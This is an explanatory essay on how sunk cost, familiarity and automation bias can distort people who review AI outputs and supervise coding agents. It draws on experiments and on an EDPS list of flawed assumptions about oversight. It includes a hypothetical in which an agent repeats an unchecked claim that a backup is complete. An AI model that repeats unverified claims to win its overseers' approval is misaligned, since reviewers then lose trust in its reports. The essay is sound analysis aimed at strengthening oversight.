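# Sunk Cost, Familiarity and Other Biases in Human Oversight of AI

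## What reviewers of AI decide and how bias can enter

Human oversight of AI means watching what an AI system does and stepping in when it goes wrong. A reviewer is a person who approves, corrects, rejects, continues or halts an AI system's output, action or operation. Radiologists who sign off AI-written reports are reviewers, and so are programmers who let a coding agent run a command. Many organisations treat reviewers as the last safeguard against a faulty system. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems and names automation bias, the habit of relying too heavily on automated output, as a tendency that overseers should stay aware of.

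Psychologists have found that people make predictable errors in judgment, some of which are relevant to reviewers of AI. People tend to persist with things they have already paid for and to judge familiar things more favourably, and they often give a machine's answer more weight than it deserves. Much of the evidence comes from studies of situations without AI, such as those involving theatre tickets, imaginary research budgets and aircraft cockpits, so applying it to AI oversight is partly inference.

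### Four decisions

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce the risks of using it. The interventions it lists range from correcting a single output, to halting a process, to retraining or redesigning the whole system. Four kinds of decision cover most of that range.

The smallest decision is whether to accept an output. For example, a radiologist reads an AI-generated report on one patient and either signs it or corrects it. Another small decision is whether to approve the next action of an agent, an AI system that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a command line. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the company's coding agent by default asked the user before running a command or modifying a file. Since August 2026, according to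 Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, several of the company's plans start in a mode that lets the agent proceed without asking each time.

That makes a third decision more important, whether to continue or halt a run. Someone who checks on an agent six hours into a large task has to choose whether to let it continue. The fourth decision is whether to keep or retire a system. A hospital may find that a tool it bought to detect bleeding in head scans has become less accurate, and must then decide whether to keep using it. In Gaube and colleagues' scheme, the first three decisions belong to real-time oversight, and the fourth belongs to slower layers, where developers or compliance officers review results over days or weeks.

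The decisions differ in how much time and money precede them. A programmer may approve hundreds of actions a day at a few seconds each, whereas a hospital retires a system once every several years, after paying for licences and training its staff. Research on sunk cost distinguishes progress decisions from utilization decisions. A progress decision is whether to invest more in something unfinished or abandon it, such as whether to halt a run. A utilization decision is whether, or how much, to use something already paid for, such as a hospital's system with two years left on its licence.

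### Why bias needs a standard

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure from a stated standard of good judgment. Baron (2012) explains in *The point of normative models in judgment and decision making* that researchers use the word only for deviations beyond random error, which they can find only by comparing people with such a standard. For a factual judgment, the standard is the right answer. Decisions rarely have a right answer, because the best choice depends on what the decider values, so researchers check instead whether a person's choices are consistent with one another.

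Both kinds of standard apply to oversight. A hospital can compare an accepted scan report with a later biopsy. Nobody can check a decision to halt a run that way, because the longer run never took place. But one can check whether a reviewer treats two runs alike when they offer the same prospects at the same further cost.

The philosopher Thomas Kelly also defines bias as a systematic departure from a norm, but a critic of his book *Bias* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that this definition is too broad. A basketball referee who always confuses one kind of foul with another departs from the rules systematically but favours neither team, so most people would call him incompetent rather than biased. The objection also applies to AI review. A pharmacist who never learned about a certain drug interaction will approve the same faulty prescription every time, and the remedy is to teach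 her about the interaction. Before calling her biased, one would want evidence that her errors vary with something that should not matter, such as whether the prescription came from a machine.

An approval rate alone reveals little about how well reviewers judge an AI's recommendations. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (European Data Protection Supervisor, 2025) cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish algorithm that rates the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed the algorithm's recommendations in 95% of cases. If about 95% of the recommendations were sound and the officers overruled the rest, they did their job well. If a fifth were wrong, the officers let most of the errors through. In *What Does It Mean to be Biased*, Hahn and Harris (2014) argue that an error should be called a harmful bias only if it appears on average, occurs across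 a broad range of situations, and does some real harm. They suggest that most research on bias fails to establish at least one of these conditions.

### Hits and false alarms

The hit rate and false-alarm rate together describe a reviewer better than the approval rate does. The hit rate is the share of faulty outputs the reviewer catches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs the reviewer rejects.

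If 20 of 1,000 AI outputs are faulty, a reviewer who rejects 15 of the faulty ones and 49 of the 980 sound ones has a hit rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. A reviewer who approves everything has a rate of zero on both but makes more correct decisions, 980 compared with 946. The first reviewer is therefore worth having only if approving a faulty output does more than about three times as much harm as rejecting a sound one. This is usually true in medicine but may not be when drafting routine e-mails.

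Hahn and Harris make the same point with mammograms. A radiologist who demands less evidence before sending a patient for further tests will find more cancers but also alarm more healthy women. How much evidence to demand depends on how common cancer is and how harmful each kind of mistake is, so it can be rational to lean towards one answer. Likewise, a reviewer may be right to lean strongly towards approving a very reliable system's work.

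Studies can use these terms in opposite ways, so readers need to check how each one defines them. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts a hit when a person accepts correct AI advice and a false alarm when they accept wrong advice, but only in cases where the person at first disagreed with the AI. A high false-alarm rate by that definition means too much trust in the AI, whereas by the definition given above it means too much suspicion.

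### Sunk cost in an agent run

A sunk cost is money, time or effort already spent that no present choice can recover. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, illustrate its pull with two friends and a football game. One won his ticket in a contest and the other paid $12. A blizzard begins, and the winner decides to stay at home, but his friend wants to go so as not to waste the money. The $12 is gone whether he goes or not, and the snow is equally cold for both. Arkes and Blumer call this greater tendency to continue the sunk-cost effect, and trace it to a wish not to appear wasteful. (Economists have also built models in which past spending is a sensible guide.)

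The same situation can arise with an AI agent. Suppose a company has an agent moving its accounts to a new database. After six hours, the agent has cost $3,000 and converted nine of ten modules, but the tenth keeps failing, and the rest are useless without it. The engineer in charge estimates that spending another $1,000 would give a one-in-five chance of a working system worth $4,000. That chance is worth $800, less than it would cost, so judging by expected value she should stop the agent, regardless of the $3,000 already spent.

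Suppose she continues anyway. If she would have halted the same run, with the same log and prospects, had it cost only $300 so far, then the past spending influenced her decision, which is the sunk-cost effect. If the amount spent makes no difference to her, but she would have halted with three modules done instead of nine, given the same odds and the same cost to finish, then she shows the completion effect, a greater tendency to continue because the goal is near. Escalation of commitment is the broader term for persisting with a failing course of action, whatever the cause. It covers both cases, as well as one in which she continues because she chose the agent herself and promised the board a result.

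Spending and progress tend to rise together, so it is hard to tell from a log which one led someone to continue a project. Conlon and Garland (1993), in *The Role of Project Completion Information in Resource Allocation Decisions*, separate the two by imagining a research manager who has surplus funds for one of two projects. One has cost $12 million and is half finished; the other has cost $200,000 and is a month from its end. A manager drawn by sunk cost would favour the first, and one drawn by completion would favour the second. But finishing a nearly complete project can also be reasonable because little remains to pay, so a researcher has to hold the remaining cost fixed to show a completion effect.

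Sunk cost is most clearly relevant to decisions about whether to continue a run or keep a system. It could also affect whether a reviewer accepts a single output, if they have spent an hour getting a model to produce a report and are reluctant to throw it away.

### Three things called familiarity

A familiarity effect occurs when a person judges something more favourably because they have encountered it, or something like it, before. In AI oversight, "familiarity" can refer to three things.

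One source of bias is familiarity with a style or kind of content. A lawyer may pass an AI-drafted clause because it reads like a hundred clauses she has seen. This may be partly because people can mistake processing fluency, the ease with which they read something, for truth or quality. Familiarity mainly matters when reviewers decide whether to accept outputs, but it also matters in the ratings that developers collect to train models. There, typicality bias, a preference for conventional text over equally correct but less usual text, could shape what later models write.

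Repetition makes a claim familiar. An agent might report four times in an afternoon that a backup is complete. By the fourth report, the reviewer may take the backup for granted, though nobody has checked it, and approve a command that deletes the original files. Repeated claims could thus affect whether reviewers approve actions and let work continue, as well as whether they accept outputs.

The third kind is familiarity with the AI system, which could affect all four decisions, but especially how closely a person supervises an agent and whether an organisation replaces a tool its staff know. The Decoder, reporting on Anthropic's usage data, writes that new users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and that users grant more autonomy as they gain experience. Anthropic attributes this to a mix of growing trust, more ambitious tasks and a better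 product. A user who has watched a system succeed 700 times has evidence that a new user lacks, so granting it more autonomy is a sign of bias only if that evidence doesn't justify it. Familiarity can also reduce trust, as in algorithm aversion, which researchers have documented in people who see an algorithm err and then avoid it even though it outperforms them.

### Automation bias and its two explanations

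Automation bias means giving an automated output more weight than its reliability warrants. It leads to commission errors, in which the reviewer accepts or acts on a wrong output, and omission errors, in which the reviewer misses a problem because the system did not flag it.

Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, illustrate commission and omission errors with examples from aviation. In a simulated engine fire, an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning, and 75% of them made this commission error, compared with 25% of those using a traditional checklist. A pilot on autopilot makes an omission error by failing to notice that the aircraft is drifting from its planned altitude because no alert sounds, even though the altimeter is in plain view. Jovchevski and colleagues hold that automation bias requires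 accessible evidence against the machine, such as the altimeter reading, which a person in that role could recognise with reasonable effort. A pilot who errs without such evidence has made a mistake but has not shown automation bias.

Research offers two explanations for why reviewers rely too heavily on a machine's cues. On the cognitive-heuristic account, people save effort by following the cue, or the absence of one, instead of looking for information and cross-checking it. On the overtrust account, people think the system is more reliable than it is, because of its reputation or their own good experience with it. Shortcut-taking explains why reviewers fail to look at contrary evidence, while overtrust can also explain why a reviewer who has seen that evidence still sides with the machine.

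Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, which is following the machine without checking, from strong automation bias, which is following it despite having paid attention to the evidence against it. They liken the weak kind to negligence. For the strong kind, they cite an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue, first alone and then with AI advice. The experts dropped their own view for the AI's in 67 of 560 assisted estimates. The change improved accuracy in 29 cases and overturned a correct assessment in 38.

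A sceptic can argue that an expert who is unsure of her own estimate acts reasonably when she defers to the AI. Jovchevski and colleagues answer that trust is miscalibrated whenever it exceeds what the system's performance warrants, however confident the person feels. This answer is more convincing for the experts' deference as a whole, which did somewhat more harm than good, than for any single case, because the expert could not know that the AI was wrong. Their other example, a trust game studied by Klingbeil and colleagues, is stronger. Among players who had judged a partner very likely to refuse cooperation, only 6% cooperated without advice, but 44% did when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged it. The same advice from a human expert had no significant effect.

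The right remedy depends on whether reviewers fail to check the system's output or check it and defer anyway. Reviewers who don't check need a reason to, while those who defer need a more accurate picture of how reliable the system is. It is still unclear which explanation holds for commission errors. Jovchevski and colleagues note that little is known about whether people who make these errors give contrary evidence too little weight or barely take it in.

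### What the EDPS thinks people wrongly assume

Bias is only one way oversight can fail. In its September 2025 paper, the EDPS, which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, lists twelve assumptions about human oversight that it considers flawed. Two concern the technology, seven concern the interaction between people and machines, and three concern how people behave.

| Assumption | The EDPS's objection | Its example |
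|---|---|---|
| The system will operate only in the conditions its designers foresaw | Real environments vary more than designers expect | In 2016 a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky, with fatal results |
| The system will hand unusual cases to a person | Many systems cannot judge their own limits | Babylon Health's symptom checker missed serious conditions such as heart attacks |
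| Automation does not influence human judgment | Outputs frame the choices a person sees | 27 radiologists reading mammograms became much less accurate when the AI's suggestion was wrong |
| A decision is not automated if a person supervises it | A person who accepts an output because a machine produced it adds nothing | Police in Durham, England, often followed an algorithm's reoffending scores |
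| Reviewers have the authority to decide | Fear of consequences or lack of power holds them back | Advisers to the UK exams regulator could not change its 2020 grading algorithm |
| People and machines together work better | Each can compound the other's weaknesses | Boeing 737 MAX pilots struggled to override an automated control system before two fatal crashes |
| Reviewers have the means to override | Poor interfaces and heavy workloads get in the way | Polish job-centre advisers could reclassify job seekers, but some managers discouraged it |
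| Explanations improve oversight | They can create false confidence | Clinicians chose antidepressants less accurately when simple explanations came with wrong advice |
| Oversight makes up for a system's faults | Subtle faults escape even trained people | Many doctors lacked the time or tools to challenge unsafe advice from IBM's Watson for Oncology |
| Reviewers know what to do | Organisations often give no clear guidance | Basque judges and police often lacked training in reading a partner-violence risk score |
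| Reviewers are able to do it | People take over badly at the last moment | The safety driver of an Uber test car was watching television when it killed a pedestrian in 2018 |
| Reviewers have fitting intentions | Targets and employers' interests pull the other way | Australian officials issued automated welfare debt notices without proper review, under pressure for volume |

Two rows in the list are based on experiments, one with radiologists and one with 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants. The other rows are based on cases in which something had gone wrong, which cannot show how often oversight fails.

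Perhaps four of the twelve concern biased judgment. Most of the rest concern authority, tools, training and incentives, which can lead to the same approvals without bias. Jovchevski and colleagues mention a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers. Many of them did not consider risk-assessment tools such as COMPAS, which estimates the chance of reoffending, especially reliable, but still preferred to use them because doing so lowered the professional risk of their own decisions.

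## When past spending and familiarity are good reasons

The Canadian judges and lawyers who preferred risk-assessment tools for their own protection may not have misjudged anything, since they had a reason, though perhaps not one a defendant would accept. Some economists and philosophers think people can also have good reasons to persist with a project because of what it has cost. In those cases, a reviewer who lets an expensive agent run continue is not necessarily making an error. A similar question is whether reviewers can have good reasons to trust a system because they know it well.

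### The standard argument

The case for ignoring sunk costs has three premises: a choice should depend only on the consequences of the available options, past costs are the same under every option, and whatever is the same under every option cannot favour any of them. It follows that past costs cannot favour continuing or stopping.

In the database migration described earlier, the expected result of stopping is $200 better than that of continuing, whether or not we count the $3,000 already spent. Including that money, the expected result is −$3,200 for continuing and −$3,000 for stopping. Excluding it, the figures are −$200 and zero.

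Arkes and Blumer hold this conclusion regardless of how much has been spent. They quote a nuclear industry executive who reasoned that no administration would abandon a $200 billion national investment, so the industry should get its steel and concrete into the ground before its opponents noticed. Arkes and Blumer accept that he may have predicted people's thinking correctly, but they call that thinking irrational.

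The third premise is hard to dispute. Critics have more to say about the other two, and about what counts as a consequence.

### What past spending reveals

*Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (McAfee, Mialon and Mialon, 2010) argues that reacting to sunk costs is often rational because the costs carry information, reputation is at stake, or money and time are limited.

*Stochastic Model for Sunk Cost Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of the first reason. When nobody knows how long a project will take, the time already spent can be evidence of the total. This can favor continuing or stopping. Suppose an agent is looking for a fault that must be in one of ten files, each equally likely. The first file has a one-in-ten chance of containing it, but after nine clean files the tenth is certain to, so the agent has good reason to continue. Now suppose an engineer estimates that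 an agent has a 50% chance of being able to fix a bug at all and, if it can, a 50% chance of succeeding in each hour. After three failed hours, the chance that it can fix the bug has dropped to 11%, which is a reason to stop.

Past spending can also be useful evidence when someone has forgotten, or never knew, why a project was funded. Conversable Economist (2011) quotes a theory by Baliga and Ely in which an investor funds a project in two stages and may forget the original forecast by the second. The amount spent in the first stage is then evidence of how promising the project once looked. An engineer who takes over a run from a colleague is in a similar position, since the colleague presumably had reasons for approving $3,000. But those reasons may be out of date, and if the colleague wrote them down, the engineer can read them instead of relying on the amount spent.

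Past spending can also rule out alternatives when money or time is limited. Suppose a clinic has spent $40,000 of its $50,000 budget for a triage tool. It cannot switch to a better tool that costs $30,000, so it can only finish the first tool or go without one.

All of this is compatible with the standard argument. The money is gone under either option, but the amount spent is evidence about future results or about which options remain, and the first premise allows both to count. This is why researchers define the sunk-cost effect with prospects held equal. If a study varies the amount spent and lets people draw their own conclusions about the prospects, researchers cannot tell bias from sensible inference.

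### Reputation

*The Sunk Cost "Fallacy" Is Not a Fallacy*, by the philosopher Ryan Doody, offers a more ambitious defence. Doody calls the sunk-cost effect "honouring sunk costs", a more neutral name. His main example is someone who paid $100 for an opera ticket but, on the night, would rather stay at home. Many people in that position feel they ought to go.

Doody compares this with two cases in which he thinks they would feel no such pressure. In one, a clerk changing a $1,000 bill accidentally hands over an opera ticket in place of a $100 bill. The customer can't get the $100 back either, but stays home without a qualm. In the other, a camper rents an expensive raincoat, the weather turns out fine, and she doesn't wear the coat just to get her money's worth.

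A dislike of losing money would apply to all three cases, so Doody turns to what he calls diachronic misfortune. People suffer it when they end up with a result they consider worse than one they could have had by choosing differently earlier. Staying at home with a paid-for ticket makes the misfortune obvious. Going to the opera hides it, because nobody else can see that the ticket holder would rather be at home, but wearing a raincoat in the sun would not hide it.

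Doody argues that people care about hiding a bad result because others choose partners and colleagues on little evidence, and a visible bad result counts against someone even if the decision behind it was sound. He suggests that people have therefore come to want a flattering story about themselves for its own sake, much as they like sweet things whether or not they contain sugar. If a person does have this desire, it can reasonably affect her choices unless something more important outweighs it.

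Doody also considers the objection that someone who attends the opera to protect her reputation is acting for the sake of something in the future, not honouring a sunk cost. Similarly, if unused tickets exploded, everyone would attend, but they would do so to avoid the explosion. In a comment on Brian Weatherson's *Sunk Costs* (2004), a blog post about an earlier defence, the economist John Quiggin made the related point that costs that look sunk may be investments in reputation. On this reading, the standard argument still holds, and the mistake was to leave reputation out of the consequences. The objection seems logically right, but Doody's main concern is whether the behaviour is rational, and the objection does not show that it is irrational.

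Weatherson is less convinced of the strategic value of a reputation for never quitting. He compares it to throwing the steering wheel out of the window in a game of Chicken, which works well until circumstances change.

Oversight adds a further difficulty, because a reviewer can protect her own reputation with her employer's money. An engineer who promised the board a working database might help her reputation by spending another $1,000 on a one-in-five chance of success, even though the company would lose $200 on average. Her choice may be rational for her, but the company isn't getting the judgment about the run that it wanted from her. If Doody is right, the temptation should be weaker when everyone can see that the run has failed, as with the raincoat.

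### Redeeming past effort

In *Sunk costs, rationality, and acting for the sake of the past* (2004), Thomas Kelly, whose definition of bias came up earlier, challenges the second premise. He argues that what one does next can affect whether something was spent in vain, though not how much was spent. In a passage that Marginal Revolution's *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* (2004) reproduces, he considers someone who wants other people's sacrifices for a cause not to be wasted. Only later events determine whether they were, so a present action can give an earlier one a value it would otherwise lack. Weatherson stresses that this is a stronger claim than the one about reputation, since it would hold even if nobody were watching.

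*Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self* (2020) defends a similar position but accepts the standard conclusion that caring about sunk costs is irrational. It argues that an investment isn't sunk as long as we can still change its significance, which is roughly what it contributes to our excellence as agents who pursue goals over time.

Weatherson's main doubt is about which past actions deserve redeeming. The Boston Red Sox kept fielding a player on a $5 million salary long after he had shown he would not justify it, and it is hard to see anything noble in that. Portmore suggests one way to decide which do. He argues that when achieving a goal is good for a person in itself, how good it is depends partly on what she has personally sacrificed for it, and not on how much effort she put in. By that measure, an engineer who has spent $3,000 of her company's computing budget has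 very little to redeem, though she might have more if she had cancelled a year of holidays.

Even then, the engineer has to weigh her wish to redeem past effort against the odds. The migration has a one-in-five chance of success, so continuing would be worthwhile only if she valued redemption at more than $1,000, on top of the $4,000 system. Four times out of five, the migration would fail and leave her with more waste to regret.

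A newer defence concerns people who cannot rank their options. IESE Business School's *No, honoring sunk costs is not always irrational* (2025) describes sticking with a past decision as a way to create stability. Suppose a hospital cannot decide whether a faster scan-reading tool is better than one that gives reasons for its results. It buys the fast one for $50,000, then switches to the other for the same price, so it has paid $100,000 for a tool it could have bought for half that. A rule of keeping the first choice would have prevented this, but the rule doesn't help once the hospital has learned that the first tool is worse.

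### A model of the felt cost of stopping

These defences do little to justify a gambler who keeps playing because he has already put $100 into a slot machine. Kleinberg and colleagues set the rational cases aside and model people like him. They measure bias with a single number, λ (lambda), which is zero or more. To someone who has spent C, quitting feels like losing λC. She therefore continues whenever the expected payoff from continuing, counting only future costs and rewards, is at least −λC. She is unbiased if λ is zero, and if it is 1, quitting feels like losing the whole sum again.

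If a company has spent $400 on an agent run and another $100 would buy a 0.4 chance of a result worth $200, then looking forward, continuing is worth 0.4 × $200 − $100, or −$20. The manager should therefore stop. Under the model, she continues if 400λ is at least 20, so a λ of 0.05, or a felt cost of five cents for each dollar spent, is enough to keep the run going. If she had spent only $250, λ would have to be at least 0.08.

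The rule includes the manager's pain over wasted money if she quits now, but leaves out any pain over the $500 she will have wasted if she continues and the run fails. That may fairly describe someone who doesn't think ahead, but a person who minds waste could well foresee minding it later.

It is easy to add this to the model. Let p be the chance of success, V the value of the result and c the further cost. Stopping feels like −λC. Continuing feels like pV − c − λ(1 − p)(C + c), because with probability 1 − p she ends up having wasted both sums. Continuing therefore wins when

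pV − c + λ[pC − (1 − p)c] > 0.

Inside the brackets, pC is the expected waste she avoids by succeeding, and (1 − p)c is the expected waste she adds by failing. If she has already spent $400, the condition becomes −20 + 100λ > 0, so λ must exceed 0.2.

| Already spent | λ needed if only quitting now hurts | λ needed if a failed run hurts too |
|---|---|---|
| $400 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| $250 | 0.08 | 0.5 |
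| $100 | 0.2 | No λ is large enough |

In the last row, only $100 has been spent, so failure would add more to the expected waste than success would remove, and a manager who hates waste has an extra reason to stop. In this example, the felt cost favours continuing only once she has spent more than $150. The difference between the columns also matters when inferring the strength of the bias from behaviour. If a manager continues after spending $250, her λ could be as low as 0.08 on one reading but must be above 0.5 on the other.

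Kleinberg and colleagues also ask whether knowing about one's own bias helps. They imagine a slot machine with a one-in-three chance of paying $10. The first round costs $3 and the second costs $4. An unbiased player plays once, for an average gain of 33 cents, and leaves. A player with a λ of one third who loses the first round feels that quitting would cost him $1. Playing again costs him only 67 cents on average, so he does. If he had foreseen this, he would have calculated that starting would lose him 11 cents on average, and he would not have played at all. He would have avoided that loss but also missed the average gain of 33 cents from playing only the first round.

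Over many steps, a person who doesn't know she is biased can lose much more than one who does. Each payment makes quitting feel more costly, so a larger payment then seems justified, and Kleinberg and colleagues prove that her expected loss can grow exponentially with the number of steps. A person who foresees her own bias never does worse than an unbiased person by more than λ/(1 + λ) of the reward, which is a quarter when λ is one third.

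Much depends on what a person expects to feel later. Kawase and Nakayoshi (2026), in *Sequential Selling with Sunk Cost Bias*, study an owner who pays to keep an unused car while waiting for a good offer. In one example she has 12 days to sell, each day costs 1, and offers fall anywhere between 0 and 8. With no bias she can expect a profit of 5.00. They then give her a λ of 1 and vary her expectations:

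- If she thinks today's regret will stay with her whenever she sells, she behaves exactly as if she had no bias. The regret is the same under every option, so it cancels out, as the standard argument says it should.
- If she expects the regret to grow with every day's costs, she accepts lower offers to get out early, and her expected profit is 4.76.
- If she feels the regret today but assumes that she will decide without it from tomorrow, she keeps raising her price. From the sixth day she is holding out for more than any buyer will offer, until the deadline forces her to sell. Her expected profit is 3.12.

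An engineer who gives a failing agent one more hour, sure that she will then judge it coolly, is making the last owner's mistake.

### Why a discount may do nothing

The λ model is about progress decisions. Utilization decisions need a different model because they often involve deciding how much to use something, not just whether to continue.

*To the Depths of the Sunk Cost* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Ichiba and Stalinski, 2025) presents a model based on mental accounting, the habit of keeping a mental tally of a purchase's price and benefits together. In standard theory, a buyer uses something until another hour of use isn't worth the time and trouble, regardless of the price she paid. A buyer with a mental account also compares the benefit so far, minus the price, with a reference point, such as breaking even. She is loss-averse, so each dollar below that point matters more to her than a dollar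 above it.

Suppose an AI tool yields $10 of benefit an hour, but each hour of use is more tiresome than the one before. The trouble is worth $10 an hour by the fifth hour and $20 an hour by the tenth. A buyer without a mental account stops after five hours, having gained $50 of benefit. Now take a buyer who wants to break even and for whom losses count double. While she is behind, an hour feels worth $20, so she is willing to go on for as long as ten hours. How long she actually uses the tool depends on the price:

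| Price paid | Hours of use | Why she stops there |
|---|---|---|
| $30 | 5 | She is already ahead |
| $50 | 5 | She has just broken even |
| $70 | 7 | She goes on until she breaks even |
| $100 | 10 | She has just broken even |
| $120 | 10 | She is still behind, but more use is too tiresome |

If the usual price is $50, a $20 discount has no effect on use, while a $20 surcharge adds two hours. Those two hours are a mistake, because they bring $20 of benefit for $24 of trouble. If the usual price is $120, a surcharge has no effect, because she is already doing as much as she can bear, while a discount to $70 cuts her use by three hours.

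If the model is right, trials that only offered discounts could have missed a real effect. However, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues tested both higher and lower prices in their own online experiment and found only a small effect and no clear asymmetry. The model also implies that a hospital's reluctance to drop an expensive tool could depend less on the price than on whether staff feel the tool has paid for itself.

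### When familiarity is evidence

Familiarity has a simpler defence than sunk cost because it is often evidence that something is right. People tend to believe a statement more if they have met it before, which is reasonable in ordinary life. There are many possible mistakes about any fact, so people who check for themselves will tend to agree on the truth more than on any particular mistake.

Repetition is stronger evidence when it comes from independent checks. Suppose a reviewer thinks a backup is equally likely to be complete or incomplete, and a check gives the right answer 80% of the time. One check that reports success raises the probability that the backup is complete to 80%. A second, independent check that agrees raises it to 94%, and a third to 98.5%. But if an agent runs one check and repeats the result in three messages, the probability stays at 80%, even though the claim may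 sound just as familiar as it would after three checks.

By the same reasoning, a system's good track record justifies less checking, but how much less depends on the stakes. Under one simple rule for when nothing is known about the error rate beforehand, the chance of an error in the next output is 1/(n + 2) after n outputs, all correct. That is 10% after eight correct outputs and 1% after 98. If checking an output costs $2 of a reviewer's time, reliably finds any error and prevents $100 of harm per error, it is worthwhile as long as the chance of an error is above 2%. After 48 correct outputs, the reviewer can reasonably stop checking every one. If an error would do $10,000 of harm, she needs almost 5,000 correct outputs before she can do the same.

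Past experience with an AI system is a good reason to trust it only if someone would have noticed its errors. If a user has accepted 700 outputs without looking at them, those acceptances are weak evidence that any of the outputs were correct.

It also matters whether the system repeats its mistakes. Familiarity is evidence that an output is correct only if correct outputs are more likely to look familiar than wrong ones. For example, an AI system might fill in 1,000 lines of a company's accounts, 900 correctly and 100 wrongly, and half of the correct lines might look like ones the reviewer has approved before. If the system rarely repeats a mistake, perhaps five of the wrong lines also look familiar. A familiar line then has a 99% chance of being correct, compared with 90% for all lines, so the reviewer is right to pass it more readily.

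Now suppose the system always books one supplier's refunds as income, and the reviewer missed this mistake the first few times. Perhaps 80 of the 100 wrong lines now look familiar, so 450 of the 530 familiar lines are correct, or 85%. Familiarity is now a slight reason for suspicion, but the reviewer still finds familiar lines just as reassuring as before.

A change of task can also make a system's record misleading. Suppose a system reads domestic invoices with 99% accuracy and foreign ones with 60%. Only 20 of its first 1,000 invoices are foreign, so it makes about 18 errors and its overall accuracy is 98%. Then the company opens an office abroad, and half of the next 500 invoices are foreign. A reviewer who relies on the record will expect about nine errors in that batch, but there will be about 100.

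## Experiments on sunk cost

Experiments on sunk cost usually give two groups the same choice and vary only how much they have already spent. In several of the best-known experiments, the two groups' prospects are not quite equal, which is one reason researchers still disagree about how strong the effect is.

### Responsibility for a failed choice

In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) used a role-playing exercise with 240 business students to study how people invest after an earlier decision goes wrong. He varied whether a student was personally responsible for the earlier decision and whether it had turned out well or badly. Students who were responsible for a failed investment put more money into the same option than those whose first choice had succeeded. A common explanation is self-justification, in which people invest more to avoid admitting that they chose badly.

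Staw varied responsibility and outcomes but not the amount spent, so his experiment is evidence of escalation of commitment, not specifically of a sunk-cost effect. Attempts to replicate it have had mixed results. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek et al., 2021) found no escalation among 365 participants, who invested more in more promising projects. FORRT's replication database entry, *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, lists that failure and one mixed result. A preregistered replication, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support for Staw's claims about responsibility.

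### The aeroplane and the theatre tickets

Arkes and Blumer varied whether money had already been spent. They asked one group of students to imagine being president of an airline company that had put $10 million into developing a plane that radar could not detect. When the project was 90% complete, another firm began selling a similar plane that was faster and cheaper to run. Asked whether to spend the last 10% of the research funds, 41 of 48 students said yes. A second group read that the company had spent nothing and that an employee had suggested building such a plane for $1 million, with the same competing plane already on the market. In this group, 10 of 60 wanted to go ahead.

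A plane built for $1 million might sound shoddy, so Arkes and Blumer repeated the second version with a price of $10 million. Again, 10 of 60 said yes. They also rewrote both stories so that the reader had no role in the company. In these versions, 37 of 58 students wanted to finish the plane, and 2 of 37 wanted to start one. Past spending therefore seems to matter even to outsiders, though less than to people who imagine being in charge.

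However, a plane that is 90% complete is also nearly finished, so the experiment cannot separate sunk cost from the completion effect as causes of the gap between 85% and 17%. The students also didn't see the prospects as equal. When Arkes and Blumer asked for the plane's chance of financial success, those who had already spent money gave an average of 41%, compared with 34% for those who had not. Later research suggests that people raise their estimates because they have decided to invest, not the other way round.

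They also asked students to imagine having booked two ski trips for the same weekend, one for $100 and one for $50, and expecting to enjoy the cheaper trip more. Of 61 students, 33 chose the $100 trip. Arkes and Blumer took this as evidence of sunk cost, but a later version casts doubt on that interpretation. Students in that version imagined having won a free trip to either destination, and 44 of 86 still chose the one worth $100. Since they had paid for neither trip, many may have assumed that the one costing twice as much must be better.

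The theatre experiment, which used real money, has a similar problem. Arkes and Blumer randomly assigned the first 60 people buying season tickets at a university theatre to pay the normal price of $15, $2 less or $7 less. They counted the tickets each person used, leaving out six people who had bought as couples.

| Price paid | People | Tickets used, first five plays | Tickets used, last five plays |
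|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | 18 | 4.11 | 2.28 |
| $13 | 19 | 3.32 | 1.84 |
| $8 | 17 | 3.29 | 2.18 |

In the first half of the season, people who paid full price used about 0.8 more tickets than either discount group. In the second half, the groups did not differ significantly. Arkes and Blumer used one-sided tests, which can detect a difference only in the predicted direction. Neither first-half difference would have reached the usual threshold for significance on a two-sided test. Oddly, the $2 discount reduced attendance as much as the $7 one.

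The main weakness is that a price can be a sign of quality. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues note that people who paid more may have expected better plays. Attending for that reason is not honouring a sunk cost, but an experimenter cannot distinguish the two motives by counting ticket stubs.

### The average effect

About 100 measurements of the sunk-cost effect, pooled from research published between 1976 and 2013, give an average of 0.50 standard deviations. If people's inclinations follow a bell curve, a person with a high sunk cost will be keener to persist than a person with a low or zero sunk cost in about 64% of random pairs, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

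The average effect is 0.58 for utilization decisions and 0.44 for progress decisions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Individual results differ by much more than the two averages do, especially for progress decisions. Time seems to have opposite effects on the two kinds of decision. The longer ago someone paid for a product, the less the payment affects how much they use it, which fits the theatre data. In progress decisions, the effect was larger when a long time passed between the first investment and the next.

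Older people show a smaller sunk cost effect in utilization decisions. In progress decisions, the effect has no clear link with age, though many of those experiments didn't report ages. However, *Age Differences in Sunk Cost Decisions for Oneself Versus a Loved One* found that older adults were more willing to abandon a failing project and start again, especially when the project was for themselves rather than for someone close to them.

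Training in economics does not clearly protect people from the sunk cost effect. Arkes and Blumer gave the ski question to 61 students in an economics class who had covered sunk costs that semester, and 20 chose the $100 trip, compared with 22 of 61 psychology students who had never taken economics. The pooled data also show no significant benefit from familiarity with economic decisions. For progress decisions, however, they include only three samples of non-students with that familiarity, so they provide little evidence about experienced managers.

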